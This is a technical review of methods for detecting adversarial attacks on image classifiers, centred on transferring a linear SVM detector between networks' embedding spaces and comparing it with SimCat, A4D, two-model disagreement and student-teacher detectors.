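Most CNNs pass their values through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit is therefore either on, with a positive output, or off. In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2022) recorded which units were on in all 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50. They looked for units that were on for most clean images and off for most attacked ones, or the reverse, and used a vote among these units to classify each new image.

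Five units gave 83% accuracy on FGSM images. Loosening the selection criterion added many more units and raised accuracy on the final test images to 89.84%. A separate detector for DAmageNet reached 90.81%. The detector wrongly flagged 14% of clean images at the setting that was most accurate for FGSM on the validation images.

In *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the vote with a linear SVM. They used only the last ReLU layer, kept 1,000 or 2,048 of its 100,352 on-off values, and compared this SVM with one trained on the penultimate embeddings. The table gives the AUROCs for 5,000 photographs from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories.

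| Attack | 1,000 on-off values | 2,048 on-off values | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| PGD | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.962 |
| C&W | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DAmageNet | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| All four together | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.970 |

Compared with the embedding, the on-off values do best on PGD, plausibly because they preserve where in the image each feature appeared. ResNet-50 computes its embedding by averaging each of 2,048 features over a 7 × 7 grid of image positions (100,352 values in total), which discards that information. The on-off values, however, don't record how strong each feature was.

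However, the comparison may be unfair. Jamil and colleagues write that they selected the on-off values independently for the clean and the attacked images, then joined the two sets. Suppose the first value in the list comes from unit 17 for clean images and unit 52 for attacked ones. If unit 17 is nearly always on and unit 52 nearly always off, the SVM can separate the groups almost perfectly even if neither unit responds to the attack. A working detector couldn't do this, because choosing which units to read would require already knowing whether the image was attacked. If the code follows the description, the figures for on-off values are unreliable. The embedding column is unaffected because it involves no selection.

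On-off patterns are also hard to carry to another network. A linear map outputs arbitrary numbers, which would have to be converted back to on or off. Vision transformers add another difficulty because they generally use a smooth activation function whose output is almost never exactly zero. Jamil and colleagues suggested sorting the activation function's outputs into a few bins by size, but they tested their on-off detectors only on ResNet-50.

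### The carried detector is a single vector

A linear detector on embeddings has none of these problems. Let z be the protected network's embedding of an image. The carried detector computes w · (Mz) + b, and writing the dot product as a matrix product gives

w · (Mz) + b = wᵀMz + b = (Mᵀw)ᵀz + b = (Mᵀw) · z + b

The carried detector is therefore a linear detector in the protected network's space, with weights Mᵀw. If the map has a constant term c, then b becomes b + w · c.

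For example, if w = (2, −1), b = −1 and M = [1 0 3; 2 1 0], the embedding z = (1, 2, 1) maps to (4, 4), and its score is 2 × 4 − 4 − 1 = 3. The combined weights Mᵀw are (0, −1, 6), and applying them to z and adding b also gives 0 − 2 + 6 − 1 = 3.

An operator can compute Mᵀw once and then run the detector without M. With VGG-19 as the protected network and ResNet-152 as the reference, the system stores 4,096 numbers instead of the 8,388,608 in M. Checking an image requires one dot product.

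Substituting the least-squares formula for M shows what the fit is really doing:

Mᵀw = (P Pᵀ)⁻¹ P (Rᵀw)

The vector Rᵀw contains the reference detector's scores, without the b term, for the images used in the fit. The right-hand side is the ordinary regression of those scores on the protected network's embeddings. Fitting the whole matrix and then applying the SVM therefore gives the same detector as fitting one linear function to predict the SVM's scores. This also holds with a ridge penalty if both fits use the same λ. The full matrix is still useful for transferring several detectors or checking how well the two spaces match.

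The identity also limits how well the carried detector can perform. Mᵀw is only one of the possible weight vectors for z, so the carried detector can't beat the best linear detector in the protected network's space on the full distribution of images, by either AUROC or error rate. It can beat a particular SVM trained there, because SVM training uses a limited sample and doesn't maximise AUROC directly. It can also beat the reference network's result, as Jamil and colleagues say it sometimes did, because the limit depends on how separable the protected network's embeddings are.

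Transferring a detector could help most when attacked images for the second network are scarce. A linear detector for VGG-19 has 4,097 parameters. With 200 attacked images and 200 clean ones, infinitely many boundaries separate the training data perfectly, and most of them may do poorly on new images. The reference SVM could have learned its weights from many thousands of attacked images, and ordinary photographs for fitting M are easy to find. But the transfer only works if a map fitted on ordinary photographs preserves the signs of an attack.

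### Which images to fit the map on

Suppose two networks have 2-dimensional embeddings and agree on every image. A clean image has the embedding (t, 0), where t depends on what the image shows, and an attacked image has the embedding (t, 1). The reference detector has w = (0, 1) and b = −0.5, so every clean image scores −0.5 and every attacked image scores +0.5.

Now fit M on three clean photographs with t = 1, 2 and 3. The second coordinate is zero throughout, so P Pᵀ = [14 0; 0 0] has no inverse and the data leave the second column of M undetermined. A common convention is to choose the solution with the smallest ‖M‖, which is

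M = [1 0; 0 0]

This map has zero error on clean photographs, including new ones. But it sends the attacked embedding (t, 1) to (t, 0), which scores −0.5, so the detector misses every attack on the second network.

Adding the attacked versions of the same three photographs changes P Pᵀ to [28 6; 6 3]. This matrix has an inverse, and the fit gives the identity matrix. The attacked embedding now stays at (t, 1) and scores +0.5.

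Real embeddings are rarely this flat, but more clean photographs won't necessarily solve the problem. If clean photographs vary in the second coordinate but do so independently in the two networks, regression will multiply that coordinate by about zero, however large the sample, even if attacks shift both networks' embeddings the same way. A ridge penalty can also shrink the multiplier of a coordinate that varies the same way in both networks. If the squares of the second coordinate add up to 0.01 over the clean images, the coordinate is uncorrelated with t, and λ is 0.01, then its multiplier is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. An attacked image then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is on the boundary.

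The choice of training images matters, and Jamil and her co-authors describe theirs in two different ways. In discussing the ImageNet results, they write that they trained the map "exclusively on adversarial images", but in the caption to their table of ImageNet mapping errors, they describe a map trained on both original and adversarial embeddings. Their footnote to Algorithm 1 explains that a plus sign in step 1 joins two sets. These are presumably the clean and attacked images, which would support the caption, but the footnote doesn't name them.

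Fitting only on attacked images can fail in the opposite way. In the toy case, the attacked embeddings are (t, 1) in both networks. Without a constant term, the fit gives the identity matrix and the detector works. With a constant term, the smallest solution is again M = [1 0; 0 0], now with the constant (0, 1), because the second coordinate is always 1. A clean embedding (t, 0) then maps to (t, 1) and scores +0.5, so the detector flags every image.

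Taking the clean embeddings from the wrong network could easily hide this failure in a test. If the clean and attacked embeddings both pass through the map, they all score +0.5 and the AUROC is 0.5, the correct value for a useless detector. If the clean embeddings instead come straight from the reference network, they score −0.5 and the AUROC is 1.

The 2023 paper is also unclear about whether the clean embeddings were mapped before scoring. The captions to its AUROC tables refer to mapped original images, but in the text Jamil and colleagues describe separating mapped adversarial embeddings from ResNet-152's own clean embeddings. Their results aren't necessarily an artefact, especially if they fitted no constant. Still, when repeating the experiment, it is safer to fit M on clean and attacked images together and to pass both through M when scoring. In actual use, every incoming image goes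 through the map, and most will be clean.

### Two attacked versions of one photograph

Pairing embeddings is simple for clean photographs because both networks receive the same picture. The FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks make a separate version of the picture for each network. Here xₚ′ is the version made to fool the protected network, and xᵣ′ is the version made to fool the reference network.

Pairing fₚ(xₚ′) with fᵣ(xₚ′), so that both networks receive the same image, as they do in the clean case, can ruin the detector. If the attack doesn't transfer, the reference network may compute a normal embedding for xₚ′. In the toy case, this pairs (t, 1) in the protected network with (t, 0) in the reference network. The best map then erases the second coordinate, even though the fit includes attacked images.

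Suppose the attack transfers only partly, shifting the reference embedding for a share q of the images, regardless of t. The least-squares map then multiplies the second coordinate by about q, and attacked images score q − 0.5. If q is 0.3, they score −0.2, and a detector with a threshold of zero misses them all. Clean images still score −0.5, so in this simple case a lower threshold would catch the attacked images. If q is zero, attacked images also score −0.5, and no threshold can separate them from clean ones.

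The alternative is to pair fₚ(xₚ′) with fᵣ(xᵣ′), each network's embedding of its own attacked version. In the toy case this pairs (t, 1) with (t, 1), and the detector works. Jamil and her co-authors seem to have done this. They introduce the mapping problem by noting that each network has its own attacked image, and they measure error against the adversarial embeddings that ResNet-152 generated. They also fed mapped FGSM embeddings to the receiving network's classifier, which was about as accurate on them as the network was on its own FGSM images. One would expect this if the map had learned to imitate the receiving network's response to its own attacks.

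DAmageNet is an exception, because every network receives the same downloaded file and the two ways of pairing are identical.

Pairing two different images limits how accurate the map can be. An attack might cause one network to classify a photograph of a husky as "wolf" and the other to classify it as "cat", and the first network's embedding may not indicate which mistake the second will make. Least squares therefore predicts something like an average over the possible mistakes. Averaging makes the category less distinct but keeps whatever the attacked embeddings have in common, which is all the detector needs.

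However, this pairing also makes good detection less informative about the networks. Suppose the reference embeddings in the toy case are instead (u, 0) for clean images and (u, 1) for attacked ones, where u is unrelated to t. The two networks' embeddings then have no information about a picture's content in common. A map fitted on both kinds of pair still has (0, 1) as its bottom row, so clean images still score −0.5 and attacked ones +0.5. The detector works because the builder paired clean with clean and attacked with attacked, which in effect gave the regression a label for each image.

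Something similar can happen with real embeddings. When the reference SVM separates the two groups well, its scores are nearly as good as labels, and fitting M amounts to regressing those scores on the protected network's embeddings. Regressing labels on embeddings is an old way to train a linear detector directly, and with two groups it gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two groups.

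Jamil and her co-authors conclude from their AUROCs that different networks learn similar adversarial features. They may be right, but if they fitted the map on both clean and adversarial images, high AUROCs could also appear without any such similarity. Shuffling the photographs within each group before fitting would help distinguish these explanations. A builder who has attacked the protected network to fit the map this way also already has the labelled images needed to train an SVM on that network directly.

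## What access the method needs, and what to use when it is missing

The carried detector is a dot product with the protected network's embedding, so it needs access to that embedding for every image it checks. Jamil and colleagues call their defence "model-agnostic", but it doesn't work on a network whose embeddings can't be read.

### Access at each stage

FGSM, PGD and C&W are white-box attacks, so Jamil and her co-authors needed the weights of every protected network to make them. DAmageNet's images can be downloaded, so they require no such access. Some attacks, such as Square Attack, also work without gradients, using only the network's outputs. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, but Jamil and her co-authors didn't use it. A builder can also skip making attacks on the protected network and fit M on clean photographs alone, but the map may then erase the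 signs of an attack.

Fitting the map by least squares requires both networks' embeddings of the fitting images, but not their gradients or weights. A vendor could therefore run the images through its network and share the embeddings without releasing the model. For VGG-19 and 16,667 images, the embeddings would contain about 68 million numbers and take up roughly 270 megabytes.

**Scoring a new image.** Scoring needs no gradients, but it does need an embedding for each new image, so a one-off export is not enough. The vendor could return the embedding along with the label. It could also store the combined weights Mᵀw, compute the score itself and return only the score, which would keep the embeddings private.

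Labels alone are not enough for fitting or scoring, because two images with the same label can have very different embeddings, and the detector depends on that difference.

### When category probabilities can stand in for the embedding

Some services return a probability for every category. As in the proof of Roeder's theorem, the logarithm of the ratio of two of these probabilities is linear in the embedding, apart from any added constant. A network with K categories therefore gives K − 1 linear measurements of its embedding. If the embedding has d numbers and d of the measurements are independent, they determine the embedding. The builder doesn't need the classification matrix, because a least-squares map fitted on the log-ratios includes the conversion from them.

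A network with 2-dimensional embeddings and three categories might have a classification matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The embedding (2, 1) then gets scores of 2, 1 and 3, and probabilities of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The log-ratios against the third category are ln(0.245/0.665) = −1 and ln(0.090/0.665) = −2. Reversing their order and signs recovers the embedding (2, 1).

ResNet-18 has 512-dimensional embeddings, so 1,000 ImageNet probabilities would generally be enough. VGG-19 has 4,096 dimensions, of which the probabilities cover at most 999 directions, and the detector loses any information in the rest. The service also has to report very small probabilities accurately. If it rounds to three decimal places, most of the 1,000 values become zero, which has no logarithm. This follows from the algebra, but Jamil and her co-authors tested only embeddings, so using probabilities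 instead is still experimental.

### What the method spares the builder

Jamil and colleagues describe the data requirement in three ways. In the introduction, they say using one network as the reference means "needing training data solely for the canonical network". In the conclusion, they claim the defence identifies adversarial inputs "without any additional training". But in the discussion, they write that the mapping "does require data from the source model during its establishment".

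These statements are compatible if "training" means training the SVM. On this reading, the builder trains one SVM on labelled embeddings from the reference network and uses the protected network's embeddings only for the regression, so each network doesn't need a separate detector.

This reading doesn't make everything in the introduction correct. Fitting M is training in the ordinary sense. More importantly, Jamil and her co-authors fitted their ImageNet maps partly or wholly on attacked images. A builder who follows them still has to attack each protected network or use a ready-made set like DAmageNet. Generating the attacks takes far more computation than training a linear SVM afterwards.

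A map fitted only on clean photographs would deliver the saving they promise. They report no AUROC for one.

### SimCat: a linear classifier on an independent encoder

Someone who can't get embeddings from the protected network can still pass the incoming image through the reference network. The simplest detector applies the reference network's SVM directly to that embedding, w · fᵣ(x) + b, without any map. This works only if an image made to fool the protected network also disturbs the reference network's embedding.

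Moayeri and Feizi took a similar route in 2021 in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*. Their detector, SimCat, uses SimCLR, an encoder trained without labels to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar embeddings to different photographs. They froze a ready-made SimCLR encoder and trained a logistic regression on its 2,048-dimensional embeddings of clean and attacked images. The logistic regression, another kind of linear classifier, has only 2,049 parameters to train.

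SimCLR was chosen because distances between its embeddings track how often people notice a difference between images. In an earlier study, participants saw a clean and an attacked image side by side for two seconds and judged whether they were the same. The share who noticed a difference correlated at 0.854 with the average distance between the two images' SimCLR embeddings, across seven types of attack at three strengths.

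SimCat's main attraction is that it needs few attacked images. On SVHN, a set of small house-number photographs, two PGD images and their clean originals gave 77.3% detection accuracy, and 50 pairs gave 94.2%. (Accuracy with five pairs is over 85% in the abstract but 82.5% in the results table.) Accuracy was lower on ImageNet with eight kinds of attack mixed together. Five examples of each attack gave 68.5% and 100 of each gave 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier on a ResNet-50 trained with labels reached 74.8% with 100 examples, so the choice of encoder helped by a few points.

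Moayeri and Feizi also left out one of the eight kinds of attack at a time and trained on 20 examples of each of the other seven. Accuracy on the omitted attack averaged 71.1%, but it was 51.1%, about chance, when that attack was C&W. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and SimCat cut the detection rate to 39.3%, and retraining on such attacks raised it to 71.7%.

SimCat does not use the protected network's embeddings, but it does need adversarial images, which have to be made by attacking a classifier. An operator without access to the protected network would have to attack a substitute. The generalisation tests vary the type of attack but not the classifier attacked, so they give little indication of how well a substitute would work.

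### A4D: CLIP and ten descriptions of a damaged image

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes A4D, a detector that can be fitted without attacked images. CLIP places images and captions in one embedding space, so it can measure how well a sentence describes a picture. A4D uses it to compare each image with ten sentences, such as "An image with corrupted pixels".

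The comparison is a cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. Write uⱼ for the image's similarity to sentence j. The operator first computes these similarities for 200 clean images from the dataset in use, which gives a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each sentence. Principal component analysis then finds the direction v in which the standardised similarities of the clean images vary most. The score of a new image is

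s = Σⱼ vⱼ (uⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

With only two sentences whose similarities are positively correlated, v is always about (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the similarities have means of 0.20 and 0.22 on clean images, and standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. An image with similarities of 0.23 and 0.24 is 3 and 1 standard deviations above those means, so it scores 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.8.

A4D is also a linear detector, like the carried one. If ẑ is the image's embedding scaled to length 1 and tⱼ is the scaled embedding of sentence j, then uⱼ = tⱼ · ẑ, and the score is a constant plus

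(Σⱼ (vⱼ / σⱼ) tⱼ) · ẑ

The detector is a single weight vector in CLIP's embedding space. It is built from sentences and clean images, whereas SimCat learns its weights from attacks.

Krakover and her co-authors tested the method on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, using seven attacks on each of four classifiers. The table gives AUROCs for four of the attacks and the average over all seven.

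| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Square | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small (a vision transformer) | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.628 | 0.982 | 0.850 |

These are good results for a detector with no access to the classifier, but the FGSM and PGD attacks made changes large enough to be fairly easy to detect. They could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), three times the 0.01 that Jamil and colleagues allowed for FGSM on ImageNet. A simple wavelet-based estimate of image noise, which uses neither CLIP nor the classifier, had an AUROC of 0.996 for FGSM and 0.974 for PGD on Wide-ResNet. Its AUROC dropped to 0.505 on C&W, where A4D was clearly better.

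Krakover and her co-authors found that C&W changes tend to follow the edges in the picture, whereas FGSM and PGD changes look more like random noise. This plausibly explains the gap, since CLIP is sensitive to noise and several of the ten sentences describe noise. That sensitivity also suggests that grainy or heavily compressed photographs could cause false alarms. The method assumes that the 200 clean images resemble the ones the operator will receive.

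Calling A4D "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no examples of attacks, is also slightly generous. Krakover and her co-authors picked the sentences by hand according to how well they worked on a validation set, and found "A noisy image" useless. They chose the principal-component score after testing it on clean and attacked images against simpler ways of combining the similarities. The DeiT-Small figures in that comparison are identical to those in the main results, so the researchers seem to have used the same images for design and testing. The other three classifiers are a fairer test. An operator can run A4D without examples of attacks, but should have some to check that the published sentences suit a new kind of image.

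### Disagreement between two classifiers

If the protected network returns its outputs, an operator can compare them with those of a second classifier. The two will tend to disagree about an attacked image unless the attack transfers to the second classifier. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018).

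One detector is an SVM trained on the joined category probabilities of two separately trained classifiers, which make 20 numbers for a ten-category problem. The SVM had a curved boundary. A flat one would struggle because disagreement depends on how the two sets of probabilities combine. For example, a high probability for "cat" from one network is normal if the other also favours "cat", but suspicious if it favours "truck". The two classifiers were VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and a small CNN and a network without convolutional layers for MNIST.

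To make the training data, Monteiro and colleagues left about half of 10,000 images clean and attacked the rest. For each attacked image, they picked one of the two classifiers at random and increased the distortion only until that classifier made a mistake. Detection accuracy was 91% to 93% for four gradient-based attacks on both datasets. Detectors trained on one of these attacks also did well on the others, while those trained on blur or random noise generalised much less.

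The reported false alarm rate is probably too low, because Monteiro and colleagues took the detector's images from the classifiers' training sets, and two networks are more likely to agree on images they were trained on. On new CIFAR-10 images, VGG-16 was wrong 7.5% of the time and ResNet-50 about 8%, so they could disagree on up to about 15.5% of clean images. Networks would probably disagree more often on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds that look nearly identical. Monteiro and colleagues left larger numbers of categories to future work.

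Scoring an image needs only the classifiers' outputs, but Monteiro and colleagues used the gradients of both classifiers to create the attacks for training the SVM. An operator who can't attack the protected network could create attacks only against the second one, so the SVM would learn from images that fool the second network instead of the protected one. A cruder rule flags an image whenever the two classifiers assign it different categories. This rule needs only the predicted labels and no training, but it has no threshold to adjust, and Monteiro and colleagues didn't test it.

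Neither version can reliably catch an image that both networks misclassify in the same way. Attacks designed to transfer between networks, like those in DAmageNet, make this more likely, although the two networks may still assign different wrong labels. The operator also has to run a second full classifier on every image.

### Students that imitate a network's features

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method for spotting defective products in factories. Ten small networks, the students, learn to predict the features that a larger network, the teacher, computes for each small patch of an image. The students train only on clean images, so their predictions should be poor when an attack makes the teacher's features unusual.

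For one patch, let T be the teacher's feature vector, Sₙ the prediction of student n, S̄ the average prediction and N the number of students. The detector computes an error e and a spread v:

e = (1/N) Σₙ ‖Sₙ − T‖², v = (1/N) Σₙ ‖Sₙ − S̄‖²

It standardises the students' error e and the spread v of their predictions using clean validation images, adds the two, and averages the sum over the image. Suppose there are two students and each feature is a single number. On a clean patch, the teacher computes 1.0 and the students predict 1.1 and 0.9, so e and v are both 0.01. On an attacked patch, the teacher computes 3.0 and the students predict 1.5 and 0.9, so e rises to 3.33 and v to 0.09.

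In Rojas's experiments, this detector needs access to the protected network. The students are separate networks, but the teacher is the attacked classifier, with the same weights. His reasoning depends on this, because an attack that changes the classifier's label has to move that classifier's features. The method as tested therefore needs more access than the carried detector, though it doesn't train on attacked images. Rojas did use FGSM images to choose between saved versions of the students, a step he describes as useful but not necessary. With an unrelated teacher, the detector would work only if the attack also disturbed that teacher, which Rojas didn't test.

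Rojas measured the area under the detection curve only up to a false positive rate of 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average share of attacked images caught over this range, which is 10% for a detector that guesses. Against PGD with a limit of 8/255, the detector averaged 100% on MNIST, 92% on SVHN, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is hardly better than guessing, even though the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. An older detector that measures how far the classifier's features lie from those of each category (the Mahalanobis distance) averaged 77% on the same ImageNet attack, but it used FGSM images in training. Rojas suspects his student models were too simple for such varied pictures, but he lacked the computing power to try larger models. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but succeeded only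 about 20% of the time on SVHN.

U-CAN, a detector by Mizrahi and colleagues, is another option for someone who can read a network's internal features but has no attacked images. It adds small auxiliary networks that refine the protected network's features to make attacks easier to detect. In tests with ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, part of ImageNet and a set of mammal photographs, it had a higher average F1 score (a measure combining missed attacks and false alarms) than earlier detectors trained without attacks.

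In the table below, someone with more access can also use the methods in the lower rows.

| Access to the protected network | Methods that become possible | Attacked images needed to build the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | SVM trained directly on its embeddings; carried detector with a map fitted on attacks against this network | Yes, made on this network |
| Weights | Student-teacher detector | No |
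| Internal features for every image | U-CAN | No |
| Embeddings for every image | Carried detector with a map fitted on clean photographs or DAmageNet | Yes, for the reference network's SVM |
| All category probabilities | Two-model SVM; carried detector on log-ratios (untested by Jamil and colleagues) | Yes |
| Labels only | Comparison with a second classifier's label | No |
| None, only the incoming images | SimCat | Yes, made on any classifier |
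| None, only the incoming images | A4D | No, but 200 clean images |

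## Results by attack: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet

Jamil and colleagues tested the transferred detector on three datasets. Only the ImageNet experiment included attacks other than FGSM, so the evidence on PGD, C&W and DAmageNet comes from one small set of pretrained networks.

| Dataset | Networks | Attacks | Detection after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One CNN and one feed-forward network, mapped both ways | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | Accuracy of 99.4% and 99.5% |
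| CIFAR-10 | Five CNNs, mapped to one another | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | AUROC up to 0.99 |
| ImageNet | Five networks mapped to ResNet-152 | FGSM with ε = 0.01, PGD, C&W, DAmageNet | AUROC from 0.75 to 0.99 |

### MNIST

The feed-forward network used here has no sliding filters, so it processes images quite differently from a CNN. When the CNN's embeddings were mapped into the feed-forward network's space, the SVM distinguished attacked digits from clean ones with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 99.9% on the feed-forward network's own embeddings. When the feed-forward network's embeddings were mapped into the CNN's space, accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.8% on the CNN's own embeddings. Jamil and her co-authors report consistent results for other values of ε but give no figures.

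These results are good, but the test is very easy. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where the pixel values are exactly zero. FGSM raises a background pixel to 0.02 wherever the gradient is positive, so counting exactly black pixels would probably catch nearly every attacked digit without a neural network. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and cautioned against evaluating a detector on MNIST alone, because the dataset seems to have different security properties from CIFAR-10.

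### CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiment used EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, all trained only on clean images. With ε at 0.05, FGSM could change each pixel value by almost 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a fairly large change for this dataset. The AUROC reached 0.99 for the best pairs.

Detection was weaker with EfficientNet-B0 as the reference network than with ResNet-18. EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified only 85% of clean images and 39.31% of attacked ones, while ResNet-18 was more accurate on clean images. Jamil and colleagues infer that a network's accuracy on clean images largely determines how well its embeddings separate clean images from attacked ones.

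Five networks and one attack are weak evidence for that inference. Failed attacks could also explain the result. If the SVM's "adversarial" training group included attacked images that EfficientNet-B0 still labelled correctly, the SVM may have learned a less clear boundary between clean and adversarial images. Retraining it without those images would help distinguish the two explanations.

To choose a reference network, a builder can compare each candidate SVM's AUROC on held-out images from its own network. This takes little compute and is a more direct guide than classification accuracy, because the carried detector amounts to a regression on the reference SVM's scores, so a poor SVM acts like wrong labels.

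### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Jamil and her co-authors mapped ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Inception-v3, VGG-19 and a vision transformer into ResNet-152's embedding space. The resulting AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, which they call "impressive", though that description doesn't fit the bottom of the range as it does the top.

If the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for clean and attacked images, an AUROC of 0.99 means that it detects 95% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate. With an AUROC of 0.75, it detects only about 24% at the same false positive rate. In earlier work by the same research group on ResNet-50, an SVM trained directly on the embeddings had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on each of these four attacks, so 0.75 is low for a supervised detector.

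The CNN results also cover only three families of network, because ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are versions of one design with different numbers of layers. The other two CNNs are Inception-v3 and VGG-19, and VGG-19 was the hardest network to map.

### Are larger perturbations easier to detect?

Jamil and colleagues found that detection worked better on DAmageNet than on the other attacks, and suggest that this is because its images differ more from the originals. They support this with the mean squared change for each attack. Taking the square root gives a typical change per pixel value, which one can compare with what is known about the attacks:

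| Attack | Reported mean squared change | Square root | Expected typical change on a 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAmageNet | 2.97 | 1.72 | 7.23 (2020 release) or about 3.8 (2019 release) |
| PGD | 1.83 | 1.35 | Depends on unreported settings |
| C&W | 1.05 | 1.02 | Depends on unreported settings |
| FGSM | 0.013 | 0.11 | About 2.55 |

The reported mean squared changes don't fit any one obvious scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no squared change can exceed 1, so the values for the first three attacks can't be on that scale. FGSM is the easiest to check because it moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε. With ε at 0.01, the mean squared change is at most 0.01² = 0.0001 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 2.55² ≈ 6.5 on a 0 to 255 scale. The reported 0.013 is 130 times too large for the first scale and 500 times too small for the second.

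Preprocessing doesn't explain it either. ImageNet networks usually divide each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.225, which would make a perturbation only about 4.4 times larger. The researchers may have measured FGSM in different units from the other attacks, which could change the order completely. If the other three figures are on the 0 to 255 scale, an FGSM perturbation of 6.5 on that scale would be the largest of the four.

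Even with correct units, the size of a change in pixels would be a poor guide to how easy it is to detect. The detector depends on how far the embedding moves along w, and the direction of the pixel changes can affect that far more than their size. In the earlier example of a unit with 150,528 inputs, changes of 0.007 that all pushed the same way raised the sum by about 10.5. Changes with the same mean squared size but random directions typically move the sum by only about 0.03.

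The group's SVM on ResNet-50 detected C&W better than PGD, although the perturbation sizes reported in 2023 were larger for PGD. This suggests that detection doesn't always improve with perturbation size, but the two papers may have used different attack settings.

The good results on DAmageNet may have a simpler explanation. Every network receives the same file, so the map only has to match two embeddings of one picture, which should be an easier regression. The downloaded files should also be checked for differences from the clean photographs in resolution or compression, since a detector could learn to recognise those instead of the attack. Saving the clean photographs in the same format and size would remove that clue.

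The size explanation also seems to conflict with another claim in the paper, that detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 depended little on ε. Both could be true if FGSM was already so easy to detect on those datasets that a larger ε made no difference. Running FGSM on ImageNet at several values of ε, with everything else fixed, would test the explanation.

### Attack settings that the paper leaves out

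Jamil and her co-authors leave out most of the attack settings needed to reproduce the ImageNet results. For PGD, they don't give the limit ε, the step size, the number of steps or whether the attack began from a random point. For C&W, they omit the confidence margin κ, the constant c, the distance measure, the number of optimisation steps and whether the attack targeted a particular wrong label. Their citation for C&W doesn't identify the version either, because it points to a 2019 guide to evaluating defences instead of the paper that introduced the attack.

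These choices could change the results a lot. For example, PGD with a tiny ε and three steps is a much weaker attack than PGD with a large ε and a hundred steps. An operator therefore can't tell from a result labelled only "PGD" or "C&W" how the detector would do against a particular version of the attack.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

Jamil and colleagues report no experiment in which they trained the SVM on one attack and tested it on another, though an operator rarely knows which attack to expect. Other detectors have often done badly on this kind of test. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) includes results for an older detector, LID, which uses the distances between an image's features and those of its nearest neighbours. When LID was trained on FGSM, its score on CIFAR-10 was 89.26 for FGSM but 66.05 for C&W. On MNIST, the score fell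 from 91.18 for FGSM to 29.05 for C&W.

The new detector in the same paper did much better. After training on an iterative relative of FGSM, it scored 95.44 on C&W and only 86.90 on FGSM on CIFAR-10. A detector can therefore generalise to other attacks, but results for FGSM alone are weak evidence about C&W. This limits what someone building a detector can learn from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments.

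*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also detected all four attacks, but without looking inside any classifier. It computed 51 numbers from each image. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients and two its edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a set of normal images. A small classifier then used these numbers to flag attacks. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test attacks matched, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they differed.

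One can't rank the two methods from these figures because one set is accuracy, the other is AUROC, and the attack settings may differ. But FeatureLens shows that these attacks can leave strong traces in the pixels. A high AUROC for the detector carried between embedding spaces could partly reflect such traces, which many networks would pick up, rather than a deeper similarity in how networks are fooled. A builder should therefore run a detector like FeatureLens on the same images. If it does as well, there is little reason to collect embeddings and fit a map.

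### Are mapped embeddings still misclassified?

Jamil and colleagues tested whether embeddings stay adversarial after mapping by comparing the reference network's accuracy on mapped FGSM embeddings with its accuracy on its own FGSM embeddings. The two accuracies were close on average. On ImageNet, the results varied more between protected networks, mainly because of VGG-19.

The match between the accuracies is more informative than low accuracy alone, which would prove very little because a map that scrambled the embeddings would also lower accuracy. If the embeddings mapped into EfficientNet-B0's space do get close to its 39.31% accuracy under attack, they can't be scrambled, since guessing among ten categories would give 10%. The match would mean much less for a network whose accuracy under attack is already near chance.

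The accuracy of the mapped embeddings follows that of the reference network, which also helps to rule out the label-preserving pseudoinverse map M*. Under M*, the mapped embeddings would have the protected network's accuracy on its own attacked images. The result suggests that the least-squares map captures something about how the reference network responds to attacks. This argument only works for pairs of networks whose accuracies under attack differ.

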